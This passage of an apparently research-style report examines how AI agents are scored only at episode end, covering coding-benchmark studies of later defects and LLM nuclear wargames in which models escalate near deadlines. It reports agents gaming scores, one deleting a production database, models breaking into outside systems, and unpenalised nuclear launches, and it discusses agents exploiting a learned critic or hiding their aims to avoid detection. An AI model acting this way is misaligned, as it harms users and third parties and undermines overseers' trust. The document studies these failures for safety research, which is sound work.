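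The audit had no effect on the score, so this could mean that the agents gave weight to events after the episode ended. But a sentence that called such trades fraud and prohibited them worked equally well, so the warning may simply have told the agents which trades were unacceptable. With either sentence, average revenue fell to about 17,000 dollars, short of the target, and the agents lost money by selling real goods below cost.

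### Paper values and real continuation

An argument for the simpler rule in Vending-Bench 2 is that an agent can't inflate its cash with a sham trade that nobody pays for. But an agent that can buy on credit can still inflate its final cash. If it buys stock for 100, with payment due after the episode ends, and sells it for 80, its final cash rises by 80 although the business has lost 20. Accrual accounting shows the loss because it records the cost of the stock as soon as the agent sells it.

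A designer could rely less on paper values by letting the business continue after the agent's episode ends. CoffeeBench already includes a simple rule-based roaster for comparison. A program like that could run the business for another 90 days, and its profit or loss could count toward the agent's score. Overpriced stock would then expire, and bills would fall due. A mistreated supplier could also raise its prices, if the simulator allowed it.

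This would make the score noisier. Over three 90-day runs, the rule-based roaster earned 3,163 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 3,475, so luck after the handover could easily affect the score more than the state in which the agent left the business. The agent would still have no reason to avoid damage that took more than 90 days to appear.

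## Coding and computer-use agents judged when the task is marked done

In a simulated business, a designer has to build a successor to find out what condition the agent left things in. With software, real people read, extend and repair the code long after its author has moved on, and public projects record what they had to fix. In 2026 several research groups used those records to follow agents' work past the point where a benchmark normally stops.

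### How a coding benchmark ends

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the agent receives a project's code as it stood before a bug fix, along with a description of the problem, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests check that the problem is fixed, and the pass-to-pass tests check that what worked before still works. The task counts as solved if every test passes, and nobody has to use the code afterward.

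These tests are an imperfect measure even of the task itself. OpenAI points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. They also leave out most of what happens later:

- Someone may have to maintain code that is hard to extend, or that contains a bug nobody notices for months.
- The agent may leave behind debugging files, running processes or changed settings.
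- It may remove options, for example by deleting the only copy of some data.
- It may harm people who have nothing to do with the task.

Some of this damage has already happened outside benchmarks. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a developer who lost a production database to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent later admitted that its tests had deleted the data by mistake, which suggests error rather than indifference. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that models taking cybersecurity tests had broken into outside organizations' systems.

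For agents that operate other kinds of software, benchmarks often inspect the final state of a simulated system. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks such as booking travel and matching invoices, and separately checks whether the agent's report is true. In 310 runs, an operation returned a status that didn't make clear whether it had worked. In 235 of them, the agent neither managed to check the result nor successfully retried. In real use, somebody else would have to find out whether, for example, a payment had gone through.

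A single verdict at the end is less useful for longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, finds that researchers are responding by scoring individual steps. Those scores help locate mistakes within a run, but they don't cover what happens after it ends.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 agent-written patches from five models (METR, 2026). Most of the patches had passed the SWE-bench tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

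The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

A maintainer's decision works as a terminal-state valuation, because an expert looks at the finished code and judges whether the project should keep it. But only some of the rejections concerned the code's future. Maintainers rejected some patches because they hadn't fixed the problem or had broken other code, and those faults were already present when the tests ran. The rejections for poor code quality, such as wordy code that ignores the project's conventions, have more to do with the people who will work on the code next.

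METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects better prompting to fix many of the problems. But the researchers made the comparison easier for the agents by deleting leftover debugging files by hand before the review and telling the maintainers not to require new tests. The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now more than a year old.

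### Agents that extend their own code

In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents write programs from scratch and then extend them in stages. The benchmark has 36 problems and 196 stages. At each stage the agent starts a new session with only the existing code and a new specification.

One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then Go, Rust and Java. An agent can build Python-specific logic into the whole program or keep the language-specific parts separate. Both versions can pass the first stage's tests, but the Python-specific one needs extensive rewriting when the other languages are added. This is a realistic example of the shortcut described at the start of this report, since the rewriting is left to a later session.

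None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests, including those carried over from earlier stages, at 14.8% of stages (29). Newer models have done little better. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra reaches 16.3% (32 stages).

Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far each program's complexity had piled up in a few large functions. They gave every function $f$ a mass:

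$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{SLOC}(f)}$$

CC is the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines. "Erosion" is the share of the program's total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Take a program with one function of 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions of 2 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 67%.

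Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code, compared with 34% in 473 public Python projects. It rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the public projects. The comparison is rough because the public projects weren't solving the same problems, but the increase within the agents' runs doesn't depend on that comparison. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240.

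Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, use real projects instead. Each of their 100 tasks covers an average of 233 days of development, which agents try to reproduce in up to 20 rounds. The score gives later rounds more weight:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\gamma a_1 + \gamma^2 a_2 + \dots + \gamma^N a_N}{\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rounds, and $a_i$ measures how well the code works after round $i$, from −1 if every test that originally passed now fails to 1 if the code matches the final human version on the tests. Because $\gamma$ is at least 1, later rounds count at least as much as earlier ones, the reverse of ordinary discounting. Suppose one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Their overall scores are both 0.5 with $\gamma = 1$, but with $\gamma = 2$ the first agent scores 0.46 and the second 0.59.

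Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had previously worked. Only two Claude Opus models did so in more than half. The weighting affects only how the researchers rank the agents, though, and they still don't count damage after the last round.

More recent models have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models build features in stages, keeping both the code and the conversation from one stage to the next. Of the requirements met at one stage, 11.4% failed a later check. Agents that received a report of a failed stage got everything working within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did best overall, finishing 72.1% of the tasks.

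Lack of skill is a better explanation for those failed repairs. End-of-episode myopia can't explain them, because the agent knew about the failure, the episode was still running, and the user was asking for a fix.

### Is agent-written code harder to build on?

An agent may fail a later task simply because the task is difficult, so to measure the effect of inherited code, researchers have to give an agent the same task twice, once starting from code written by a human and once from code written by an agent.

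In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects and had agents write them again. They kept only replacements that passed the original tests, then gave an agent a further issue to solve. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents usually did worse when building on agent-written code than on the original code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on one benchmark. Exceptions included GPT-5, which did slightly better with agent-written code on two benchmarks.

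Standard complexity measures generally didn't explain the difference. The clearest predictors were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. This is a reason to be cautious about SlopCodeBench's erosion figures, since code can look worse without making the next task harder.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They arranged real changes into 100 sequences of three tasks. Agents attempted each later task starting from the developers' code and, separately, from their own. The researchers tested five coding systems with two models each. In the table, success means the agent solved the new task and all tests from earlier tasks still passed.

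| Condition of the agent's own code | Later tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The definition accounts for part of the gap in the second row, because an old failure counts against the agent until the agent fixes it. But agents also solved the new task 7.6 points less often in those cases. When their own code passed all the earlier tests, they did about as well as with the developers' code.

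Most of the harm to later tasks therefore came from work that had already failed its own tests. An agent trained on those tests would lose reward for such failures straight away, so end-of-episode myopia explains little of this harm. However, these sequences had only three tasks, usually in small projects, and the next user of the code was always another agent. A person might find the same code much harder to follow.

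The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement, but the tests may explain more of it. If the replacement functions handled errors differently in ways the original tests didn't cover, they could pass and still cause trouble later. More thorough tests would have exposed some of those problems as ordinary failures.

### Defects that surface months later

In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) looked directly for this kind of damage. Their benchmark, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of changes to real projects. In each pair, the second change fixed a defect that the first had introduced, typically about three months earlier. An agent receives only the first task, but the researchers run the tests for both.

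A change to the testing tool pytest altered how it recognized isolated Python installations. The change passed review, but some installations lacked the file pytest now looked for. Twenty-three days later, users reported that pytest was collecting tests from installed packages.

The 11 models solved the original task 60.7% of the time on average, but solved it and avoided the later defect only 14.8% of the time. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 24.5%. In one case, a single extra line would have prevented the defect, but none of the models added it.

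These figures don't show that agents are more careless than people. The researchers selected changes in which a human developer had introduced the defect, so the original human patches would score zero. The benchmark also doesn't penalize needless precautions, so an agent could do well by writing bloated code.

### Skill, attention or indifference

Poor code could mean that an agent can't do better, doesn't notice the problem, or notices it and gives it no weight. Foresight-SWE rules out inability as the explanation for most of its defects. When Patel and colleagues described the later defect to five of the models, the models fixed it 91.2% of the time. Without the description, the same models both solved the original task and avoided the defect 19.9% of the time.

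The researchers then tried prompts that asked the agent to take more care. One told it to consider cases that the task description didn't mention, and another had it review its finished patch. Each cell gives the share of cases in which the agent solved the original task and avoided the defect, followed by the share in which it solved the original task, with or without the defect.

| Model | Usual prompt | Look ahead | Review the patch |
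|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.4% / 84.4% | 31.6% / 82.5% | 24.1% / 69.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.5% / 77.8% | 32.5% / 75.5% | 35.8% / 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.0% / 59.9% | 13.7% / 44.8% | 18.4% / 57.1% |

The two stronger models could find some of the defects but usually didn't look. Looking for defects also made every model solve fewer of the original tasks. If developers reward only the original tests, training will tend to discourage this checking. This could produce an agent that overlooks later defects out of habit, without ever deciding to ignore them.

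In a similar experiment in SlopCodeBench, a prompt that listed common kinds of bad code cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, so the model could write cleaner code than it normally did. But the share of stages that passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The prompt improved the initial code more than it affected the trend, and most models' code still deteriorated from one stage to the next.

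Neither experiment changed what would happen to the code afterwards, so neither can show whether an agent gives the future any weight. A researcher could do that by giving the same task with three different endings:

1. The code will be deleted as soon as the tests finish.
2. Another team will maintain it for a year, but only today's tests count toward the score.
3. Another team will maintain it for a year, and the repairs it needs will lower the score.

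An agent that weighs later events should write better code under the second ending than under the first. If the code improves only under the third, the agent is responding to its score and not to the other team. If the code never improves, the agent probably lacks the skill or doesn't believe the prompt. Mentioning another team might also remind the agent to be careful in general, so the researcher would need a fourth version with a request for care and no mention of the future.

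To check whether the agent had noticed a defect, the researcher could copy the finished session and ask the copy what might go wrong. If the copy names the defect straight away, the agent probably had the information it needed to notice it while working. But the question might prompt the copy to do a search that the agent hadn't done.

### Knowing a consequence and acting on it

An agent may be able to work out a consequence when asked but ignore it when acting. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) demonstrates this with 60 small stories about time travel, in which the agent can read some records, then go back and change something. Under one rule, whatever it has read must stay true.

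In one story, a dance can go ahead only if a golden dragon head was on a van that left on Saturday. The agent can go back in time and load the head. A photo taken after the van left has a 70% chance of showing the head still in the hall. If the agent looks at the photo and sees the head, it can no longer load the head, so looking first cuts its chance of success from 100% to 30%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 read records like this in 56% of runs, GPT-6 Luna in 39%, Claude Haiku 5.5 in 28% and DeepSeek Flash in only 4%. The first three models seem to have understood the rule. After reading the record, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the change they had just made impossible, and when Sonnet attempted it, it nearly always said that the attempt would fail.

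A general reminder in the rules prevented between a third and a half of these mistakes. Putting the same reminder under every record cut the rate to between 1% and 6%, although the reminder didn't identify which records were dangerous. None of the reminders helped GPT-4o mini, an older model.

In these stories, the lost option counted fully toward success and was lost before the episode ended, so indifference to what happens after the episode can't explain the mistakes. The models could reason about the consequence, but often didn't when it should have changed their choice.

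### Training on the aftermath

One proposed remedy is to extend training records to include what happened after the task ended. A typical record contains only the task, the agent's actions and the test result. If an agent got around an access restriction to finish a job, the extended record might show an administrator discovering the workaround, a team working out what else the agent had changed, and a customer dealing with an outage. Most shortcuts don't end in disaster, so the record would often show that nothing much happened.

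The agent would learn to forecast these continuations from its own actions. With enough practice, the forecasts might start to influence its choices without a reminder. Zhang's results give this idea some support, since warnings worked best when attached to a particular choice. But that experiment changed prompts, not training, and no one has published a test of the proposal itself.

Developers would score the forecasts on accuracy, so an agent couldn't do well just by overstating the risk. A common scoring rule sets the penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave the actual outcome. Suppose one shortcut in 20 causes an outage. An agent that always forecasts a 5% chance gets an average penalty of 0.20, while one that always forecasts 50% gets 0.69.

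However, an accurate forecast doesn't give the agent a reason to care about the result. An agent could predict the loss in the original shortcut example perfectly and still take the shortcut. Training on the aftermath should help most when the agent already gives later events some weight but fails to consider them in time.

Developers could go further and subtract the predicted harm from the reward. This would be terminal-state valuation with a learned $\Phi$. The agent could learn to exploit the forecaster's mistakes, as Li and colleagues' language model exploited its critic's. Formal penalties for side effects face related problems.

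If most real shortcuts go undiscovered, accurate records could also teach agents that, and an agent with hidden aims could use better forecasts to avoid getting caught. Recording the harm separately from the investigation would help, because an outage would then appear in the record even if nobody traced it to the agent. Some continuations might also describe effects on later models, which could encourage an agent to protect its successors.

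People or models could invent the continuations, but the agent would then learn their guesses about what happens afterward. Software projects offer real continuations in the form of bug reports and repairs, though these take work to collect. Patel and colleagues began with 11,609 possible pairs of changes for Foresight-SWE, and only 492 passed their checks.

A developer could train an agent on pairs like these and test it on different projects, without any prompt to look ahead. If the agent avoided more of the later defects and still solved as many of the original tasks, the training would have worked in practice, though it might only have taught the agent to recognize common bugs. To find out, the developer could tell the agent that its code will be deleted after the tests. The agent would then take fewer precautions if it had learned to consider what happens after the task, and just as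 many if it had only learned better habits.

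## Simulated nuclear crises with and without a deadline

None of the coding studies changed what an agent knew about the end of its task, but Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closer to doing so. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, in some games with a stated deadline and in others without one. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time, but when there was a deadline it escalated sharply and won most games.

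### What the models were playing for

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. One country had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army. On each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had made theirs.

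There were 30 actions to choose from. The models saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each action a number for the analysis. These are some of them:

| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
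| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Launch several tactical strikes and threaten a strategic one |
| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centers |

The numbers don't measure damage. Actions 850 and 950 are threats, while 450 and 725 are actual nuclear attacks.

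The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two sides' numbers. Threats against cities counted for less unless either side had already used a nuclear weapon. A side that got five points ahead won at once by knockout. If neither side did, the one with more territory on the last turn won.

The result depended only on final territory, not on the number of dead, the condition of either country, or anything after the last turn. Nuclear fighting did weaken both armies during the game. If both sides chose 450, each lost about 23% of its conventional forces in that turn. On the last turn, though, those forces had no further use.

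The briefings did mention what would follow the crisis, mostly for the loser:

| Scenario | Stated deadline | What the briefing said about losing or backing down |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | None | Allies would defect to the rival |
| Power Transition (two versions) | None | The rising power would stay subordinate, or the leading one would decline |
| Resource | Turn 15 | The loser would get none of the disputed minerals |
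| First Strike | Turn 15 | Failing to strike first would mean certain destruction |
| Regime Survival | Turn 20 | The nation would lose its independence |
| Standoff | Turn 12 | It would be a major strategic defeat |

Only First Strike described what would follow a nuclear victory, and it was encouraging: the side that struck first would probably "survive and dominate".

### GPT-5.2's change of behavior

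The table leaves games between copies of the same model out of the win counts.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75%. The median of the highest-numbered action it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900.

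Accidents account for some of that increase. Whenever a model chose an action of 125 or above, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war (1000) twice, both times by accident, after choosing 950 in one game and 725 in the other. It played each deadline scenario twice, so we can recover all eight of its peaks from the ranges Payne reports. Replacing the two accidental 1000s with the actions GPT-5.2 chose lowers the median peak from 900 to about 790, assuming it hadn't gone higher earlier in those games. Other accidents may have raised some of the remaining peaks, since 18 of the 21 games had at least one, but the increase is too large for the two known accidents to explain on their own.

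Some of the escalation came in the last two turns of a game. In a Resource game against Claude, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, turn 15. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won. In Standoff, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 of 12 and thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won by knockout. In Regime Survival, GPT-5.2 chose only 175 and 80 on turns 17 and 18, then ordered several tactical strikes on turn 19 of 20. The accident rule turned those strikes into full strategic war.

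Six of the 12 deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. Some clustering is inevitable, because a game without a winner must stop at the limit. But Payne counts 11 of the 12 as knockouts, in which one side pulls five points ahead, so at least five of those six ended that way.

Some of the most extreme actions came early, however. GPT-5.2's other accidental strategic war happened on turn 5 of 15 in the First Strike scenario. Gemini, the only model to choose full strategic war deliberately, did so on turn 4 of the same scenario.

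### Turn 40

The games without a deadline were not really open-ended. They stopped after 40 turns, and the models knew that. Two games got that far.

In one of them, Claude played a declining power against GPT-5.2. On turn 40 Claude announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175), but threatened GPT-5.2's cities instead (850). Payne's counts of wins and knockouts imply that Claude won this game by knockout on that turn.

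Claude reached 850 in 64% of its games, sometimes as early as turn 7, so this may not be the end-game effect it looks like. The reasoning Payne quotes for turn 40 also doesn't mention that the game was about to end. Claude called its position catastrophic and argued that accepting the losses "would trigger cascade effects globally". Those effects could only have come after the game, so Claude was at least writing as if the aftermath mattered.

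In the other, more informative game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played the Alliance scenario, and neither escalated above 125 in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. The losing copy held back even on turn 40, when it had no later turns to protect and escalating could not have made its result any worse. However, Payne says the models knew about the 40-turn maximum but doesn't say whether they knew how a game that reached it would be decided.

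### What else changed with the deadline

Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines cannot be fully separated from those of the scenarios they came with. All four deadline scenarios differed from the others in more than timing. The models were told in Regime Survival that "all options must be considered", and in First Strike that success required decisive nuclear action.

The instructions may have differed too. A commenter in nick238's Hacker News thread *Shall we play a game?* quotes a complaint that the prompt in the code for the deadline games included a statement that nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake". If the games without a deadline lacked that line, the difference in prompts could explain part of the change.

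Claude's and Gemini's average actions hardly changed under a deadline. We might expect both to have escalated more if the briefings simply pushed every model toward nuclear weapons. But both were already escalating without a deadline, and GPT-5.2 only reached their level when it had one.

The samples are also small. If the deadline made no difference and GPT-5.2's six wins fell at random among its 12 games against rivals, all six would land in deadline games about 3% of the time, which is unlikely but possible. The opponents also differed. Claude, the strongest player in games without a deadline, was GPT-5.2's opponent in three of its four games of that kind and three of its eight deadline games.

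Payne briefly mentions a better comparison. In some First Strike runs without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 de-escalated even though it was told in the briefing that its survival depended on striking first. The story was the same as in the runs with a deadline, which suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but Payne gives no figures for these runs.

### Indifference, good play or a story about defeat

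Escalating on the last turn was good play under these rules. A losing side could avoid defeat only by escalating, and retaliation and the loss of its own forces, the usual reasons for caution, no longer affected the result. In Queue of Cars, the dangerous move also became the best one when time was nearly up.

The scoring rule can't fully explain GPT-5.2's behavior, though, because by that rule it played well with a deadline and badly without one. Escalation would also have been good play on turn 40, when the losing copy of GPT-5.2 held back. Escalating earlier in the game also paid off for Claude, which won all six of its games without a deadline against other models.

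Indifference to the aftermath has the same problem with turn 40, and it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 limited its targets. In Regime Survival, GPT-5.2 specified strikes "explicitly avoiding population centers", which gained it no territory. On the last turn of the Resource game, it wrote that nuclear use "could invite retaliation", although the opponent had no turns left to retaliate. A model may write such things out of habit, so they are weak evidence that it cared about the outcome, but an agent that considered only its score would have had no reason to write them.

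The stories in the briefings fit the results somewhat better. Briefings with a deadline gave a date for defeat and often made it sound permanent. Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that it abandoned when defeat looked certain. In a short account of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne quotes GPT-5.2 describing its acceptance of risk as "high but rational under existential stakes". A model that reasons this way may be giving a lot of weight to the future, which the briefing has mostly described as one in which it loses.

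If so, a designer could first change the briefing to describe what a nuclear victory would leave behind, such as ruined cities and hostile neighbors. If the model still played as before, the designer would have to penalize it for the damage.

### A single decision in the last round

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play only the last round of a game. Each model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource and is the only side with nuclear weapons. After this round, a summit will freeze the situation permanently. The model picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 8 is full-scale conventional war and 10 is a nuclear launch that eliminates Beta and wins the game. Beta can't go above 8 or retaliate.

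Each model made the decision 30 times in each of three situations. The table shows how often five of the models launched when the prompt was in English.

| Model | Alpha losing, 10% to 55% | Level at 30% each | Alpha winning, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
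| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |

The other four models launched in 79% to 100% of runs in every situation.

In the last column, which is the most useful here, a side gains only if its level is higher than its opponent's. Alpha can therefore win without a launch by choosing 8, which ensures that Beta gains nothing. An agent that gave even slight weight to the people of Beta should prefer 8 to 10, but GPT-5.2 launched every time. In one explanation, written in Japanese, it pointed out that the launch had no modeled downside. It behaved much more like an indifferent agent here than in Payne's games.

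Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. It launched only when Alpha was losing. With the sides level, it passed up a guaranteed win, even though choosing 8 would probably have led to a draw.

We can't tell how much the final round contributed, because Touchent didn't test a version with more rounds to come. In the prompt, Touchent also presented the decision as an academic game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and didn't mention casualties. Touchent used the game format because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. Like the Civilization players, these models may have launched because they saw that nobody would be hurt.

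The results also depended on language. With a Japanese prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate fell from 93% to 17% when the sides were level and from 40% to 0% when Alpha was winning. Another Claude model translated the prompts, which might have affected the result. But telling Sonnet to reason in Japanese while keeping the rest of the prompt in English also reduced launches, from 93% to 37%. (The 93% is higher than the 40% in the table because telling the model to reason in English made it launch more often.) The payoffs and the deadline were the same in every version, so they can't have determined the choice alone.

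In one Japanese run, Sonnet did not launch even though Alpha was losing. Its response raised the question of what position the country would be in after the summit, although nothing after the summit counted toward the score. Sonnet launched in 90% of the Japanese runs in which Alpha was losing, so this reasoning was unusual.

### Escalation in earlier simulations

Models also escalated in simulations with no prize for being ahead on the last day. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model run eight countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They told the models how long the simulation would last, which turn it was, and that actions would have real-world consequences. All five models escalated to some degree, often with little warning,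 and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Rivera and colleagues chose 14-day runs because shorter ones gave them too little information and longer ones cost too much. They calculated an escalation score after each run, but the score was not the agents' objective. Since every run had the same length, we can't tell whether knowing when a run would end affected the agents' behavior.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, play through a two-move crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5's choices statistically matched the experts' on 13 of 21 possible actions, and GPT-4's on 8. The models were more willing than the experts to escalate on the first move, but the second and last move showed no clear pattern. That isn't what we'd expect from end-of-episode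 myopia, but the game was a poor test of it because it had only two moves and the second didn't depend on the first.

A short addition to the prompt can reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the 14-day game ten times for each version with Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. Asking each agent to write down de-escalation strategies before it acted cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76, or 57%. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others cut the score by 28%. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, cut the score by up to 48%.

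The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear actions to zero, but there had been only about six in the ten original runs. The score on the last day fell from 11.1 to 6.5. That is still more than twice the new average, so tension kept building over the two weeks, though from a lower level.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Results from one small model in one fixed-length game can't support a conclusion that broad. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so we don't know how much restraint hindered them. A game with a deadline, where a player that holds back loses, would be a harder test of a prompt like this.

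### Do these games tell us about real crises?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models provide data about language models and not about people. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment under pressure, which can't be measured once models replace the human players.

This is a good reason not to use GPT-5.2's behavior to predict how presidents would act. It matters less here, because the question is how AI agents behave near the end of an episode. Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the strategic writing that models learn from, which covers threats and resolve much more than ending a war or accepting defeat. In Payne's games, eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games, with or without a deadline.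 A model that rarely considers losing as an option will find fewer alternatives to escalation as time runs out.

Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. This might help if a model escalates because its training text describes few other ways for a crisis to end, but it would do little if the model has correctly inferred that escalation wins the game.

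### How human games handle the last turn

People who play wargames have the same incentive to risk everything on the last turn. A common remedy is to end the game after a random number of turns. Several editions of the tabletop game Warhammer 40,000 did this with a die. After turn five the game continued on a roll of 3 or more, after turn six it continued on a 4 or more, and it always stopped after turn seven. A player who made a reckless attack on turn five therefore had a two-thirds chance of facing a reply.

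The protection weakened as the game went on and disappeared on turn seven. Luck also decided some games, because a plan that needed six turns failed whenever the game stopped after five. In a tournament of only 21 games, that extra noise would make the players harder to compare.

Another remedy is to count the damage against the player. As with the shortcut, the penalty $c$ for using nuclear weapons has to exceed what the player gains by using them. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, that gain is $q - p$, where $p$ is the chance of winning without nuclear weapons and $q$ is the chance of winning with them.

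A player who is ahead, with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 1$, gains only 0.1 from a strike, so any penalty $c$ above 0.1 is enough to deter it. A player who is behind on the last turn has $p = 0$, so if a strike would win 60% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.6. A penalty that works in the middle of the game may therefore fail on the last turn, and the designer has to set it for the player who gains most from a strike. In Payne's games, $c$ was zero on the last turn.

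In the Cold War board game Twilight Struggle, nuclear war ends the game at once, and the player whose turn it is loses. Even a player who is far ahead would lose by starting a war, but experienced players have learned to exploit the rule by forcing the opponent to play a card that starts one on the opponent's own turn. A rule this strict would also have made Payne's experiment less informative, because any competent player would have avoided nuclear war whether or not it cared about the people in the cities.

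After the last move of a professional wargame, the players usually meet for a debrief and explain their decisions. Panda and Reddie consider the debrief essential to the analysis. An officer who launched on the final turn may have to justify it to colleagues, and knowing this in advance could encourage restraint. It could also make players more cautious than they would be in a real crisis. A debrief would restrain a language model only if the model gave some weight to a conversation held after its score was final.

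## Rewarding an agent for what it leaves possible

A penalty for nuclear strikes works only if the designer thinks of nuclear strikes beforehand. In most tasks, an agent could damage too many things for anyone to list them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, proposed a reward that doesn't need a list. At the end of an episode, the agent gets extra reward for how well it could do other tasks in the world it leaves behind. Breaking a vase then lowers its reward, because some of those tasks need the vase.

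An older remedy rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This fails when the task itself can't be undone. An agent making an omelette loses all of this reward when it breaks the eggs, so it has no further reason to avoid setting fire to the kitchen.

### The future-task reward

In state $s_T$, which the agent reaches at step $T$, the extra reward is

$$\beta \, D(s_T) \, \bigl[ F(1) \, V_1(s_T) + F(2) \, V_2(s_T) + \dots \bigr]$$

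- The numbers 1, 2 and so on stand for the possible later tasks. Task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state starting from $s_T$.
- $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state of the world as a possible goal and make them all equally likely.
- $V_i(s_T)$ measures how well the best possible policy could do task $i$ from $s_T$. It is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal ten steps away has a value of 0.904, and an unreachable goal has a value of 0.
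- $D(s_T)$ is 1 if the episode ends in $s_T$ and $1-\gamma$ if it continues.
- $\beta$ (beta) is the weight on later tasks relative to the current one.

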